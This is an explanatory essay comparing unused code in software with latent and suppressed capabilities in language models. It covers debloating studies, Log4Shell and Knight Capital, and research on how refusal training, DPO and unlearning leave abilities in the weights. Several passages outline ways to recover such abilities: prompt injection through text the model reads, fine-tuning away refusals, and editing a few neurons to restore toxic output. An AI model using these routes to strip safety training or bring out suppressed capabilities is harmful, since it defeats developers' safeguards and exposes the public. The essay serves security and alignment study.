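# Unused and suppressed capabilities as attack surface in deployed language models

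## Unused code, unused capabilities and the access an attacker needs

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train a general model on an enormous body of writing, and other firms then use it for narrow tasks such as answering customers or summarising contracts. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on such a model needs it to explain overdraft fees and block lost cards. The same model can also write sonnets, debug software and draft a letter in a stranger's name, and its developer may have trained it to refuse some requests that it could otherwise fulfil. Abilities that a model has but its deployment does not use or normally show are called latent capabilities. The security questions are whether an attacker can gain access to them and what a defender can do about it.

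### Code that nobody needs

Engineers of ordinary software have long had a similar problem, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A system's attack surface is the set of parts that an attacker can reach and use to cause harm. In its glossary entry *attack surface*, the US standards agency NIST focuses on the points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Researchers who study surplus code also apply the term to the code behind that boundary.

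Debloating means removing code that a given deployment does not need. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024) link this surplus code to third-party libraries, which save developers time but bring their own dependencies and vulnerabilities. According to NASA, spacecraft software components reused from earlier projects also typically contain features that the new mission does not require. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) divide surplus code into two kinds. Some is unnecessary for every user, such as library functions that load into memory but never run. The rest is unnecessary only for particular users, such as support for an obsolete image format that one customer in a thousand still opens.

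Code that nobody needs may still be reachable, unlike dead code, which no execution can reach. In the final draft of a standard on vulnerabilities in programming languages, ISO/IEC (2024) gives the example of a program that sets a variable to zero, then runs function A if the variable equals zero and function B otherwise, so function B is dead. If the program instead read the variable from a settings file, and every customer's file contained a zero, function B would still never run, but anyone who could edit the file could run it. Function B would then be unused code, and part of the attack surface. Unused code may also be poorly maintained, since developers seldom exercise or update code for rare cases (*Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating*, 2024).

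Dead code becomes part of the attack surface only when something allows it to run. The developer may have been wrong to think it was dead. ISO/IEC describe programs in which the language's rules for matching names select a function that its author believed would never run. The configuration may also change. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of XYQ*, quotes an avionics standard that distinguishes dead code from deactivated code, which runs only in certain configurations, for instance when a technician sets a hardware pin. An attacker may also use a memory error to send execution to an address of their choosing, and Keaton's draft lists dead code as a possible "jump" target for such an attack. MITRE's *Dead Code Elimination* likewise warns of dead code that someone has "maliciously forced to execute".

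So "dead" describes what happens while the program runs by its own rules, and an attacker who can rewrite the rules has a longer list of reachable code. The same point matters a good deal for language models. (Usage varies between fields, incidentally. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same thing, which is reasonable for a team whose main worry is accidents and less so for one that expects intruders.)

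### Inside the model

A language model has very little code in the ordinary sense. Most of what it can do is stored in its weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model serves users. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights as it processes an input. Weights are roughly like a program file on disk, and activations are like the contents of memory while the program runs.

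The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Bau Lab, a research group that teaches a course on the subject, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea of the residual stream to describe what happens next. The residual stream is a running sum. Each layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result back, which a 2026 review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* sets out in equations that reduce to

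$$x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the total before step $i$ and $f_i$ is that step's computation. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token. Since every layer reads the same sum, anyone who can add a vector to it partway through can influence everything downstream. Steering works this way.

Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training is the further training that follows. In the pipeline that NIST (2025) describes, post-training begins with a small set of example answers for the model to imitate. People then compare pairs of outputs, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce text that the second model scores highly. According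 to NIST, pretraining gives a model "a variety of capabilities and tendencies", and developers use post-training to curb the unwelcome ones. NIST adds that attackers can later target this curbing to recover what it suppressed.

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, while a tendency is what it usually does. Post-training affects both, and developers increasingly rely on it for new skills, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. But the safety part of post-training works largely on tendencies. A thousand refusals show only that the model tends to refuse, since it may still have the capability, and one success would be enough to show that it does.

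*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical difficulty for outside evaluators. A model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following a safety instruction in its system prompt, the text that a deployer places before each conversation. An evaluator who cannot see that text may be unable to tell which.

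### Four kinds of latent capability

Latent capabilities differ in what stands between them and the user, and the bank's assistant can supply an example of each kind.

A deployed model can have capabilities that the deployment does not need and nobody has suppressed. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant for help with a child's chemistry homework and get it, though the bank never wanted to offer this. For a tutoring company running the same model, homework help is the product, so whether the capability is surplus depends on who is using the model. The capability is present in both deployments. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, observe that developers usually serve every user and request from one access point with identical weights, and they propose least-privilege models as an alternative.

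Other capabilities sit behind refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Suppose a customer asks for a text message that impersonates the bank's fraud department, and the assistant declines. It very probably could write the message, since it helps the real fraud department word its alerts. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) classes refusal training among the methods that mainly suppress a capability rather than remove it. The example suggests that one reason is that the forbidden message and the legitimate one require nearly the same skill.

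Unlearning is a stronger measure, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose a chosen body of knowledge, using one set of material to forget and another to retain. The bank's supplier might have done this with the parts of virology most useful to a weapons-maker, long before the bank signed its contract. If the method worked, a customer who asked about them would get a vague or wrong answer because the model no longer had the knowledge. However, Siddiqui and colleagues note that several research groups have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that later re-emerge. Until someone has tested a particular model thoroughly, it is safer to describe its unlearned capabilities as targeted for removal than as removed.

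The last kind is switched off at the interface. The bank does not want its assistant giving investment advice, so it installs a filter that discards any reply recommending a particular share. The model still writes the recommendation, but the customer never sees it. Similarly, if the bank leaves the payments system unconnected, the model can write a valid transfer instruction but has nowhere to send it. Neither measure changes the model's weights, so the model would still give investment advice to anyone who reached it by a route without the filter.

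A capability can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, the model might refuse to write the fake fraud alert, and a filter might block it if the refusal failed. The term "suppressed capability" covers only capabilities that training has made the model withhold while much of what they need remains in the weights. That includes the fake fraud alert, and the virology if unlearning left enough of it behind, but not the homework or the share tips.

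### Three levels of access

Whether any of this is attack surface depends on who is attacking and what they can touch.

The bank's customers have text-only access, so they can only type messages and read the replies. An attacker with this access can use only prompt-reachable capabilities, which are those that some text input can bring out of the unmodified model. People who aren't customers can also attack through text. NIST describes attackers who never talk to the model and instead alter documents or web pages that it will read. For example, a stranger who knows that the bank's assistant summarises transactions could send a customer one penny with a carefully worded payment reference. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators are currently limited to text-only access too, so they see roughly what customers see.

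A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more access. The user uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the user then queries the copy. The copy's weights stay on the developer's servers, but the user has changed them. NIST classes this as a form of "model control" and lists attacks that use it to remove refusals. The bank's customers have no such service, though a contractor with the bank's developer account might.

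Full access means holding the weights, or an equivalent ability to read and change the model's internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, as does a thief with a copy of a closed one. They can edit activations during a computation or retrain the model towards any objective. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) calls attacks that modify activations or weights "tampering attacks", to distinguish them from attacks that work through the input. The bank's filter doesn't affect this attacker, who isn't using the bank's server. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that input and output filters remain useful in a deployment but cannot stop someone from adapting the weights. A developer also cannot recall a public release once people have copied it.

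An attacker who can only prompt a deployed model may be able to get fuller access elsewhere. If the bank's assistant runs on an open-weight model, a customer can download the same model, study it with full access and use what they learn to write a better prompt. Using a closed model gives only partial protection, since some adversarial inputs found on open models also work on other models, according to NIST.

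*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a firm that deploys someone else's model as its standard case of partial, or "grey-box", access. The firm has the prompts, logs and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. A bank in that position can filter and monitor, but it cannot remove a capability from the model. Charnock and colleagues instead use "grey-box" to mean a limited view of the model's internals together with the ability to fine-tune it on one's own data. Because the term has both meanings, it is safer to describe who can change what than to rely on the colour labels.

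### What the software remedies take for granted

Software engineers can remove unused code, isolate it, or show that nothing reaches it. Each remedy relies on facts about code that engineers rarely state because they are so familiar.

Unused code can be removed only if it can be separated from the rest of the program. The tools that Alhanahnah and colleagues survey remove instructions, blocks of instructions, functions or whole files, all of which have clear boundaries. How much this improves security in practice is a separate question. A network's weights have no such marked boundaries, and it may be impossible to separate the skill behind the fake fraud alert from the skill behind the real one.

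Reachability analysis tools draw a call graph, a map of which functions can call which, and flag any code the map leaves out. This relies on explicit connections, and Brown and colleagues caution that some tools mishandle indirect calls even in ordinary programs. A language model has no comparable map from prompts to capabilities, since its layers all read from and write to one shared sum and what they do depends on the input. That leaves testing, but AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* points out that code that never ran during a test campaign may still be reachable, because the tests may have gaps. Tests of a model leave very large gaps because, as Charnock and colleagues note, sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs.

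One tool in the survey by Alhanahnah and colleagues divides an application among several containers, which are sealed-off environments for running software. This kind of isolation makes sense only if the application can be split into separate parts and the engineer knows which channels between them to leave open.

A capability removed from a network might return when the network is trained further, whereas a deleted function does not return when someone patches the rest of the program. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain, and that a little further training on a related task revives them.

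An experimenter can test each assumption for one named capability and one level of access. The first test is whether a defender can remove the capability by deleting part of the network while the model still does the bank's ordinary work. The second is whether anyone can put a limit on what an attacker with that access could bring out, beyond counting failed attempts. The third is whether restoring the capability after the deletion takes the attacker as much data and computing power as teaching it to a model that never had it.

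## How unused code is exploited and how much its removal helps

Researchers have run such checks on ordinary software for years. They delete the code that a deployment does not need, see which known flaws are removed with it, and test whether the program still works. Nobody can exploit code that has been removed, but in practice the benefit depends on where the flaws are and how accurately the tool removes only unneeded code.

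### Three features that nobody was using

Symfony is a framework, ready-made code on which developers build websites in PHP. Until 2018 it supported a header, a line of metadata in a web request, that could replace the address a visitor had asked for with a different one. The header was intended for sites running on Microsoft's IIS web server. According to *CVE-2018-14773*, the entry for this flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database, Symfony never checked that it was running on IIS, so anyone who could send a request could use the header on any kind of server. An attacker could ask for a harmless page, pass a firewall or access check that examined only that page's address, and receive a different one. Symfony's developers fixed the flaw by dropping support for the header.

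*Less is More* (Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019) traces the code further. Drupal, a popular system for running websites, had the same vulnerability because it used Symfony's libraries, and Symfony's vulnerable lines derived from another framework, Zend. A Drupal site on a Linux server thus had an exploitable flaw in a feature it had no use for, in code that Drupal's developers had not written.

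Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write their logs. Log4j's lookup feature replaced certain expressions in log messages with values fetched from elsewhere. One type of lookup could contact a remote server and, in many configurations, load and run code from it. Programs routinely log text that strangers supply, such as the user name in a failed login, so an attacker only had to get the right expression into a log.

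The lookup feature worked as designed, but most of the programs that contained it never needed a log message to contact another machine. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, first restricted the feature and then removed lookups in messages entirely. Administrators who could not upgrade immediately could delete the one component that performed the remote lookups, and their programs continued logging as before.

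Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 without being attacked. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the case in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. One of Knight's systems filled customers' "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in that system, relied on a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, "present and callable". In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

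In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the update to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes that server turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC also found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

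Power Peg resembles function B in the ISO/IEC example, which is harmless as long as every settings file contains a zero. But Power Peg also got worse after Knight retired it. It had no known fault at the time, but two years later the engineers created one by changing something else, and nobody noticed because Power Peg was no longer being run.

Knight planned to delete the old code, which was a sound remedy, but failed to check that it had been deleted from every server. Disabling a feature gives less protection than deleting its code. Amin Azad and colleagues mention a WordPress donation plugin with a flaw that attackers could exploit even on sites that had disabled the plugin, because its code was still on the server.

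### Deciding what users need

Removing code in advance is harder than these cases suggest, partly because nobody yet knows which feature will be at fault. Someone trimming a program has to work out what its users need and delete the rest. Amin Azad and colleagues did this with usage profiles, which are records of the code that runs during ordinary use.

The study used four PHP applications: phpMyAdmin, which manages databases; MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia; WordPress, for blogs and other websites; and Magento, for online shops. The researchers found tutorials for each application through a search engine and turned 46 tutorials into 302 scripted tasks, such as deleting a database and checking that it had gone from the list. A crawler followed links through the application, a testing tool clicked and typed at random for 12 hours for each type of user, and a vulnerability scanner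 sent malicious inputs. The scanner triggers errors that no tutorial covers. Any code it reached stayed in the program, which made the experiment a somewhat harder test of debloating.

While all this ran, a profiler on the server recorded every line of code that executed. The researchers then tried two levels of removal. File-level debloating deletes a file if none of its lines ran. Function-level debloating also deletes unused functions from the remaining files. They did not delete individual lines within a function, because this changes the function's logic and a slightly different request might then break the program. They replaced the removed code with a placeholder that would shut the application down cleanly and log the request if anything tried to run it.

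To measure the effect on security, they located 69 known vulnerabilities in the applications' source code, choosing the most severe of those reported since 2013, and checked which ones disappeared. On average, file-level debloating cut the code by 33.1% and function-level debloating cut it by 46.8%. The slides for Amin Azad and colleagues' talk give the vulnerabilities removed from each application:

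| Application | Vulnerabilities located | Removed at file level | Removed at function level |
|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in vulnerabilities of up to 60%, is the result for phpMyAdmin. Across all four applications, removing unused functions eliminated 27 of 69 vulnerabilities (39%), while removing only unused files eliminated 13 (19%). The share of vulnerabilities eliminated was only loosely related to the share of code removed. Magento lost 71% of its code and three of its eight vulnerabilities, while WordPress lost 31% of its code and two of its 20 vulnerabilities. WordPress keeps its core functions in relatively few files, and the researchers found such programs harder to trim than modular ones. Flaws in the handling of cookies and cryptography also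 usually remained, presumably because almost every user needs that code.

The method's obvious weakness is that a profile contains only what somebody thought to do while the profiler was running. *Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues, 2023), which two of the three researchers worked on, presents a more cautious tool and compares it directly with the earlier method. The tool reads the web server's existing logs to see which pages people have visited, then uses a call graph to keep every function those pages could call, even if it has never run.

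The only upload in the earlier method's profile of WordPress was a PNG image, so the method deleted the code for other media files, and users of the trimmed version could upload only PNGs. Minimalist would keep the code for the other formats because the same upload page can call it.

Jahanshahi and colleagues tested both methods on 45 vulnerabilities in several versions of WordPress, phpMyAdmin, Drupal and Joomla, another system for running websites. Minimalist removed 18% of the code and 17 of the vulnerabilities, or 38%. The earlier method removed 53% of the code and 33 vulnerabilities, or 73%. But with the earlier method, about a third of users' actions failed when they varied slightly from the profile, for example by choosing a different option from a menu. When the researchers sent 1,055 varied requests to the versions of WordPress and phpMyAdmin that Minimalist had trimmed, none reached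 a deleted function.

One vulnerability in phpMyAdmin accounts for part of the gap, and much of the rest has a similar cause. The flaw was in the data export module, where an attacker could run commands with a specially crafted database name. The earlier method removed the flaw along with all but one of the export functions, while Minimalist kept the functions and the flaw. An administrator who never exports anything would be better off with the earlier method, but one who exports in several formats would probably have to put the code back.

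The 38% is not a reliable general rate for PHP applications, because phpMyAdmin supplied 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities and 12 of the 17 that Minimalist removed. Minimalist removed five of the 20 vulnerabilities in the other three applications, and none of those five were among the four in WordPress.

### Gadgets

Unused code can help an attacker even if it contains no flaw of its own. A package that never runs can still supply gadgets, short pieces of existing code that an attacker chains together to make a program do something it was not written to do. phpMyAdmin 4.7.0 came with 45 external packages, and Amin Azad and colleagues could delete 38 of them completely.

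Gadgets became important because modern systems generally block programs from running code in memory they can also write to. An intruder who exploits a memory error to write new instructions therefore cannot run them, but can still use the program's own instructions. In return-oriented programming, a common form of code-reuse attack, the intruder takes over the stack, an area of memory that includes the addresses that functions return to when they finish. The intruder fills the stack with the addresses of gadgets in a chosen order. Each gadget ends in a return instruction, which sends the processor to the next address on the stack, so the gadgets run in that order. Other variants use gadgets that end in jumps or calls.

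PHP applications have an equivalent. They often store an object as text and rebuild it later, and an attacker who can alter the text may be able to make the application build an object of any class in its code, including classes from packages it never uses. Some functions run automatically when PHP creates or destroys an object, and attackers build their chains from these. Amin Azad and colleagues checked their applications against a public collection of known chains and found six cases where an application contained a package with one. File-level debloating removed four and function-level debloating removed all six. This is good evidence about known chains, but the check couldn't cover undiscovered ones.

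The security benefit of removing code is harder to judge in compiled programs. Several studies of debloating tools counted gadgets before and after trimming and offered the drop as evidence of better security. In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) object that an attacker needs only a few suitable gadgets, and that a tool can remove thousands without touching those few. They also show that trimming creates new gadgets, because the compiler translates the remaining source code differently when the code around it changes.

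Their worked example is `curl_version`, a function in libcurl, a library for transferring data. They deleted eight lines of its source code. The relevant machine code originally had three blocks, with a jump between some of them. The deletion removed the jump and merged the three blocks into one. Compilers reorder instructions within a block to make them run faster, and this compiler now had more instructions to reorder together. The original code ended in three gadgets. One of them disappeared, but the new order created two more, so the shorter function had four gadgets instead of three.

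The deletion also changed gadgets that the compiler had never intended to produce. On the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers, instructions vary in length, and an attacker can direct the processor to start in the middle of one. The original function ended with these bytes:

`48 83 c4 18 5b 5d c3`

If the processor starts from the first byte, it adjusts the stack, restores two saved values and returns. If it starts from the fourth, it reads `18 5b 5d` as a single instruction that subtracts from a number in memory, and then returns. The trimmed function still ended in `5b 5d c3`, but different bytes came before them, so starting partway through an instruction gave a different set of gadgets.

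To measure how common this is, Brown and Pande used two tools to make 21 trimmed versions of 13 software packages. The total number of gadgets fell in all 21. Yet in every version, about a third or more of the remaining general-purpose gadgets were new, and in roughly half, the new ones outnumbered the old.

They then looked at what an attacker could do with the remaining gadgets. One of their measures lists 11 kinds of operation that a practical attack may need, such as loading a value or adding two numbers, and counts how many the available gadgets can perform. Aggressive trimming removed 40% of libcurl's gadgets, but the number of operations available rose from nine to ten. Across this list and two stricter ones, attackers gained at least one new operation in four of the 21 versions, only lost operations in 15, and saw no change in two. Trimming therefore reduced attackers' options more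 often than it increased them, though the measure covers only short gadgets in the program itself, not longer gadgets or shared libraries. The gadget count fell in every version, so it could not be used to tell the good results from the bad ones.

A new gadget does not by itself make a program vulnerable, because the attacker still needs a memory error to get started. Trimming also has one fairly dependable benefit that depends little on the number of gadgets. A prepared attack contains a list of gadget addresses, so it fails if the gadgets have moved. Brown and colleagues examined 136 trimmed programs and found that in 109 of them no gadget remained unchanged at its old address. An attack written for the standard version would fail on these, but an attacker with a copy of the trimmed version could write a new one.

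### Whether the trimmed program still works

The same comparison by Brown and colleagues covered ten debloating tools and 20 programs, ranging from small utilities to the web server nginx. On programs of medium or high complexity, only 22% of attempts produced a program that could pass a performance test. The researchers then wrote a tool that gave each trimmed program the same inputs as the original and compared the outputs, which should match for kept features and differ for removed ones. Of the 90 trimmed programs that had passed the earlier test, 25 crashed or produced errors, and another 39 still had features that the debloating tool should have removed. Only 13% of all attempts produced a sound program without the unwanted features.

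The success rate depended heavily on the kind of surplus code. Tools that removed code unnecessary for every user, mostly unused library functions, succeeded in half of their attempts. Those that removed features unnecessary only for particular users succeeded in about 3%. The standard is strict, since a program that works perfectly but keeps one unwanted feature counts as a failure. Still, removing particular features is what a deployment with narrow needs requires. (Two of the ten tools came from the researchers themselves. One of these produced no working program at all, so bias towards their own products does not seem to be much of a problem.)

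Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, suggest that the usual way of checking trimmed programs has hidden much of the damage. Many tools use test cases to determine which code to keep, and their developers then judge the result with more test cases, so anything that both sets miss goes unnoticed. The researchers therefore trimmed 11 programs by hand to produce correct versions for comparison. For `mkdir`, a command that creates folders, they kept only the option for setting permissions and the code it needed, which left 52% of the code. Two people trimmed each program independently, and their agreement averaged about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

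With hand-trimmed versions available, the researchers could measure two kinds of error. If $B$ is the code of the original program, $G$ the code in the hand-trimmed version and $D$ the code that a tool leaves behind, then

$$\text{false removal} = \frac{|G \setminus D|}{|G|} \qquad \text{false retention} = \frac{|D \setminus G|}{|B \setminus G|}$$

False removal is the share of needed code that the tool deleted, and false retention is the share of unneeded code that it kept. A tool that deletes nothing scores 0% on false removal and 100% on false retention. Bilal and colleagues tested eight tools and could calculate scores for seven of them. The eighth, RAZOR, works directly on compiled programs, which are hard to match line by line with source code. These are the averages:

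| Tool | How it decides what to keep | False removal | False retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Test runs | 71% | 9% |
| CHISEL | Test runs | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Test runs | 55% | 24% |
| Cov_A | Test runs and static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |

The three purely static tools, which examine code without running it, are scored by whole functions and the others by lines, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Overall, though, the scores show that tools that rely on test runs delete much of the code the program needs, while static tools leave most of the unneeded code in place.

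The worst result came from BLADE, which wrongly removed 94% of the needed code from the text editor `sed`. The researchers had asked for a version that could run scripts. A script can use almost any feature of `sed`, so their own hand-trimmed version kept 92% of the program, while BLADE kept roughly what its tests used. The high percentage of code removed would have looked like a success to anyone who didn't know that almost all of the program was needed.

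Much of the missing code handled errors. For example, `mkdir` has code that reports a problem when the operating system fails to create a folder, perhaps because the disk is faulty. No user input can cause such a failure on demand, and test suites do not simulate it, so Cov treated the code as unused and deleted it. Bilal and colleagues argue that writing more tests of the usual kind would not help, because those tests vary only what the user types, not the condition of the surrounding system.

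Other deletions made the programs dangerous. `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from a file, normally stops with an error message if the user names too many files. Three tools deleted that check, so the program could enter an infinite loop. In `rm`, which deletes files, CHISEL removed the code that sets the safety options to known values at the start and the checks that stop the program when it can no longer determine which files it is working on. BLADE removed an initial value in `mkdir`, which creates folders, so the names of new folders could reveal parts of the program's memory.

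BLADE also damaged its own test environment. `rm` contains a check that prevents it from following the entries in each folder that refer to the folder itself and its parent. BLADE deleted this check, and when it ran the program to see whether the tests still passed, `rm` deleted the folder containing the test machine's basic commands.

Removing too little code can also be harmful if part of an unwanted feature is left behind. The researchers used Cov_A to trim the compression program `gzip` so that it would only decompress files, but some of the compression code remained. When a user tried to compress a file with the trimmed program, it deleted the original without producing a compressed version.

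Only some of this applies to the PHP studies. Bilal and colleagues point out that Amin Azad and colleagues also relied on observed use. This did cause problems, such as uploads that accepted only PNG files. But the PHP applications lost whole functions, each replaced by a placeholder that stopped the application, so a mistaken deletion would normally show up as a broken feature. Tools like BLADE and CHISEL instead delete lines from the middle of functions and let the rest run. Brown and colleagues mention one tool, CARVE, that lets developers replace deleted code with their own, such as an error handler, but someone has to write and maintain it.

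### What a count of removed flaws can measure

Brown and colleagues did not count removed vulnerabilities in their own comparison because they consider them a poor guide to a tool's quality. If a flaw is already known, installing a patch is usually easier and safer than debloating. If it is unknown, debloating will remove it only if it is in code the user does not need, and nobody will be able to tell that it has gone. They think that whether debloating removes a flaw depends much more on the user's needs and the flaw's location than on the quality of the tool.

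This is a good reason not to rank tools by the number of vulnerabilities they remove. It is a weaker objection to using past vulnerabilities to estimate what removal could achieve, since those vulnerabilities were once unknown too. A site that had deleted Symfony's support for the IIS header in 2017 would have been safe from a flaw that the developers did not fix until 2018. In effect, the PHP studies estimate the share of serious flaws that are in code a particular set of users can do without. That share ranged from none to more than half, depending on the application and on how many broken features the users would tolerate.

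A count of removed vulnerabilities can be misleading because it includes unreachable ones and omits any that the removal reintroduces. Brown and colleagues describe a study that counted vulnerabilities removed from library functions that the program could not reach, except in contrived circumstances. They also cite a finding by Qian and colleagues that a tool known to remove vulnerabilities had reintroduced old ones.

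The evidence for removal is strongest when a reachable flaw is in a self-contained feature that the deployment does not use, as with the header and the remote lookups. Deleting the feature then protects against the flaw whether or not attackers already know about it. For a whole program, the number of lines, gadgets or known flaws removed is weak evidence of safety unless someone has also checked what an attacker can still reach and whether the remaining code handles errors as it did before.

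## What refusal training and unlearning leave in the weights

Training makes slight adjustments to millions or billions of weights at once, so an engineer can't read through them to confirm that a capability is gone, as they could with a function deleted from a file. Researchers have tried to find out what survives by comparing a model's internal workings before and after training, and by measuring how little it takes to bring the old behaviour back.

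### How preference training reduces toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what happens to toxic language, mostly insults and obscenities, when a small model called GPT-2 medium goes through preference training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no second model to predict people's preferences and trains the language model on them directly. Each example has a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and training minimises the average of

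$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a continuation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from an untouched copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the polite text over the toxic one more strongly than the original did. Nothing in the formula rewards erasing anything.

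To find where the toxic words came from, the researchers looked at the model's neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of them, and each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Together they read the residual stream $x$ and add to it

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

where $f$ gives a large number if $x$ points in much the same direction as the key, and a number close to zero if it points away. Roughly speaking, the key determines when a neuron fires, and the value determines which words become more likely when it does. Some values turned out to promote swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of these from the residual stream cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

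DPO cut the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Instead, tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a consistent offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons fired less. Most of the earlier neurons had shifted in the opposite direction to the offset, but they were inactive on these prompts, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative $m_i$, which reversed the shift's effect. The toxic neurons were in much the same position as Knight's Power Peg, which was still installed but no longer triggered.

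Lee and colleagues then strengthened the keys of seven toxic neurons, out of about 98,000 in the model, so that the residual stream would trigger them again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model's fluency barely changed.

Later work has revised the part of this account that attributes DPO's effect mainly to quieter toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2 medium and three newer models before DPO and set their toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons in this way accounted for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

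The rest of the effect was spread across the whole network. DPO made slightly more than half of all neurons push the stream away from toxicity and the others push it toward toxicity. Some of the helpful neurons had toxic values and became less active, and others had values that opposed toxicity and became more active. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes into the original models, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma.

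Deleting a few bad neurons would therefore do almost nothing to make Llama polite. The result also makes it less likely that changing seven neurons would undo DPO in a larger model. But DPO again left the values in all four models almost unchanged, so the central finding stands. Swearing takes little skill, so this finding doesn't show whether a more complicated ability would also survive training.

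### Old skills under a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied skills directly by building small models for artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what each model could do. One model learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter appears in a string, and the letter to count was nearly always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a".

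The model could get every answer right by counting the "a"s and adding one, and this is in effect what it learned. It did well on strings that fitted the pattern and badly on others. The counting skill was still intact beneath the "add one" wrapper. A simple classifier could read the number of "a"s from the model's intermediate layers, and removing between five and 15 neurons made the model go back to counting "a"s.

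The wrapper's thickness depends on the training. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned in larger steps, the old count sometimes became harder to read from the intermediate layers. The change can also be spread over many layers, as DPO's offset was. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises a model for straying from the original.

### How RMU scrambles a topic

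Unlearning is supposed to go further than either of these. One widely studied method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced along with a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. As *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) summarises it, training makes the model's activations random on the texts to forget, $F$, and leaves them as they were on the texts to retain, $R$. In symbols, it minimises

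$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the retained texts. The first term pulls the activations for every forbidden text towards the same meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for everything else where they were in the original model.

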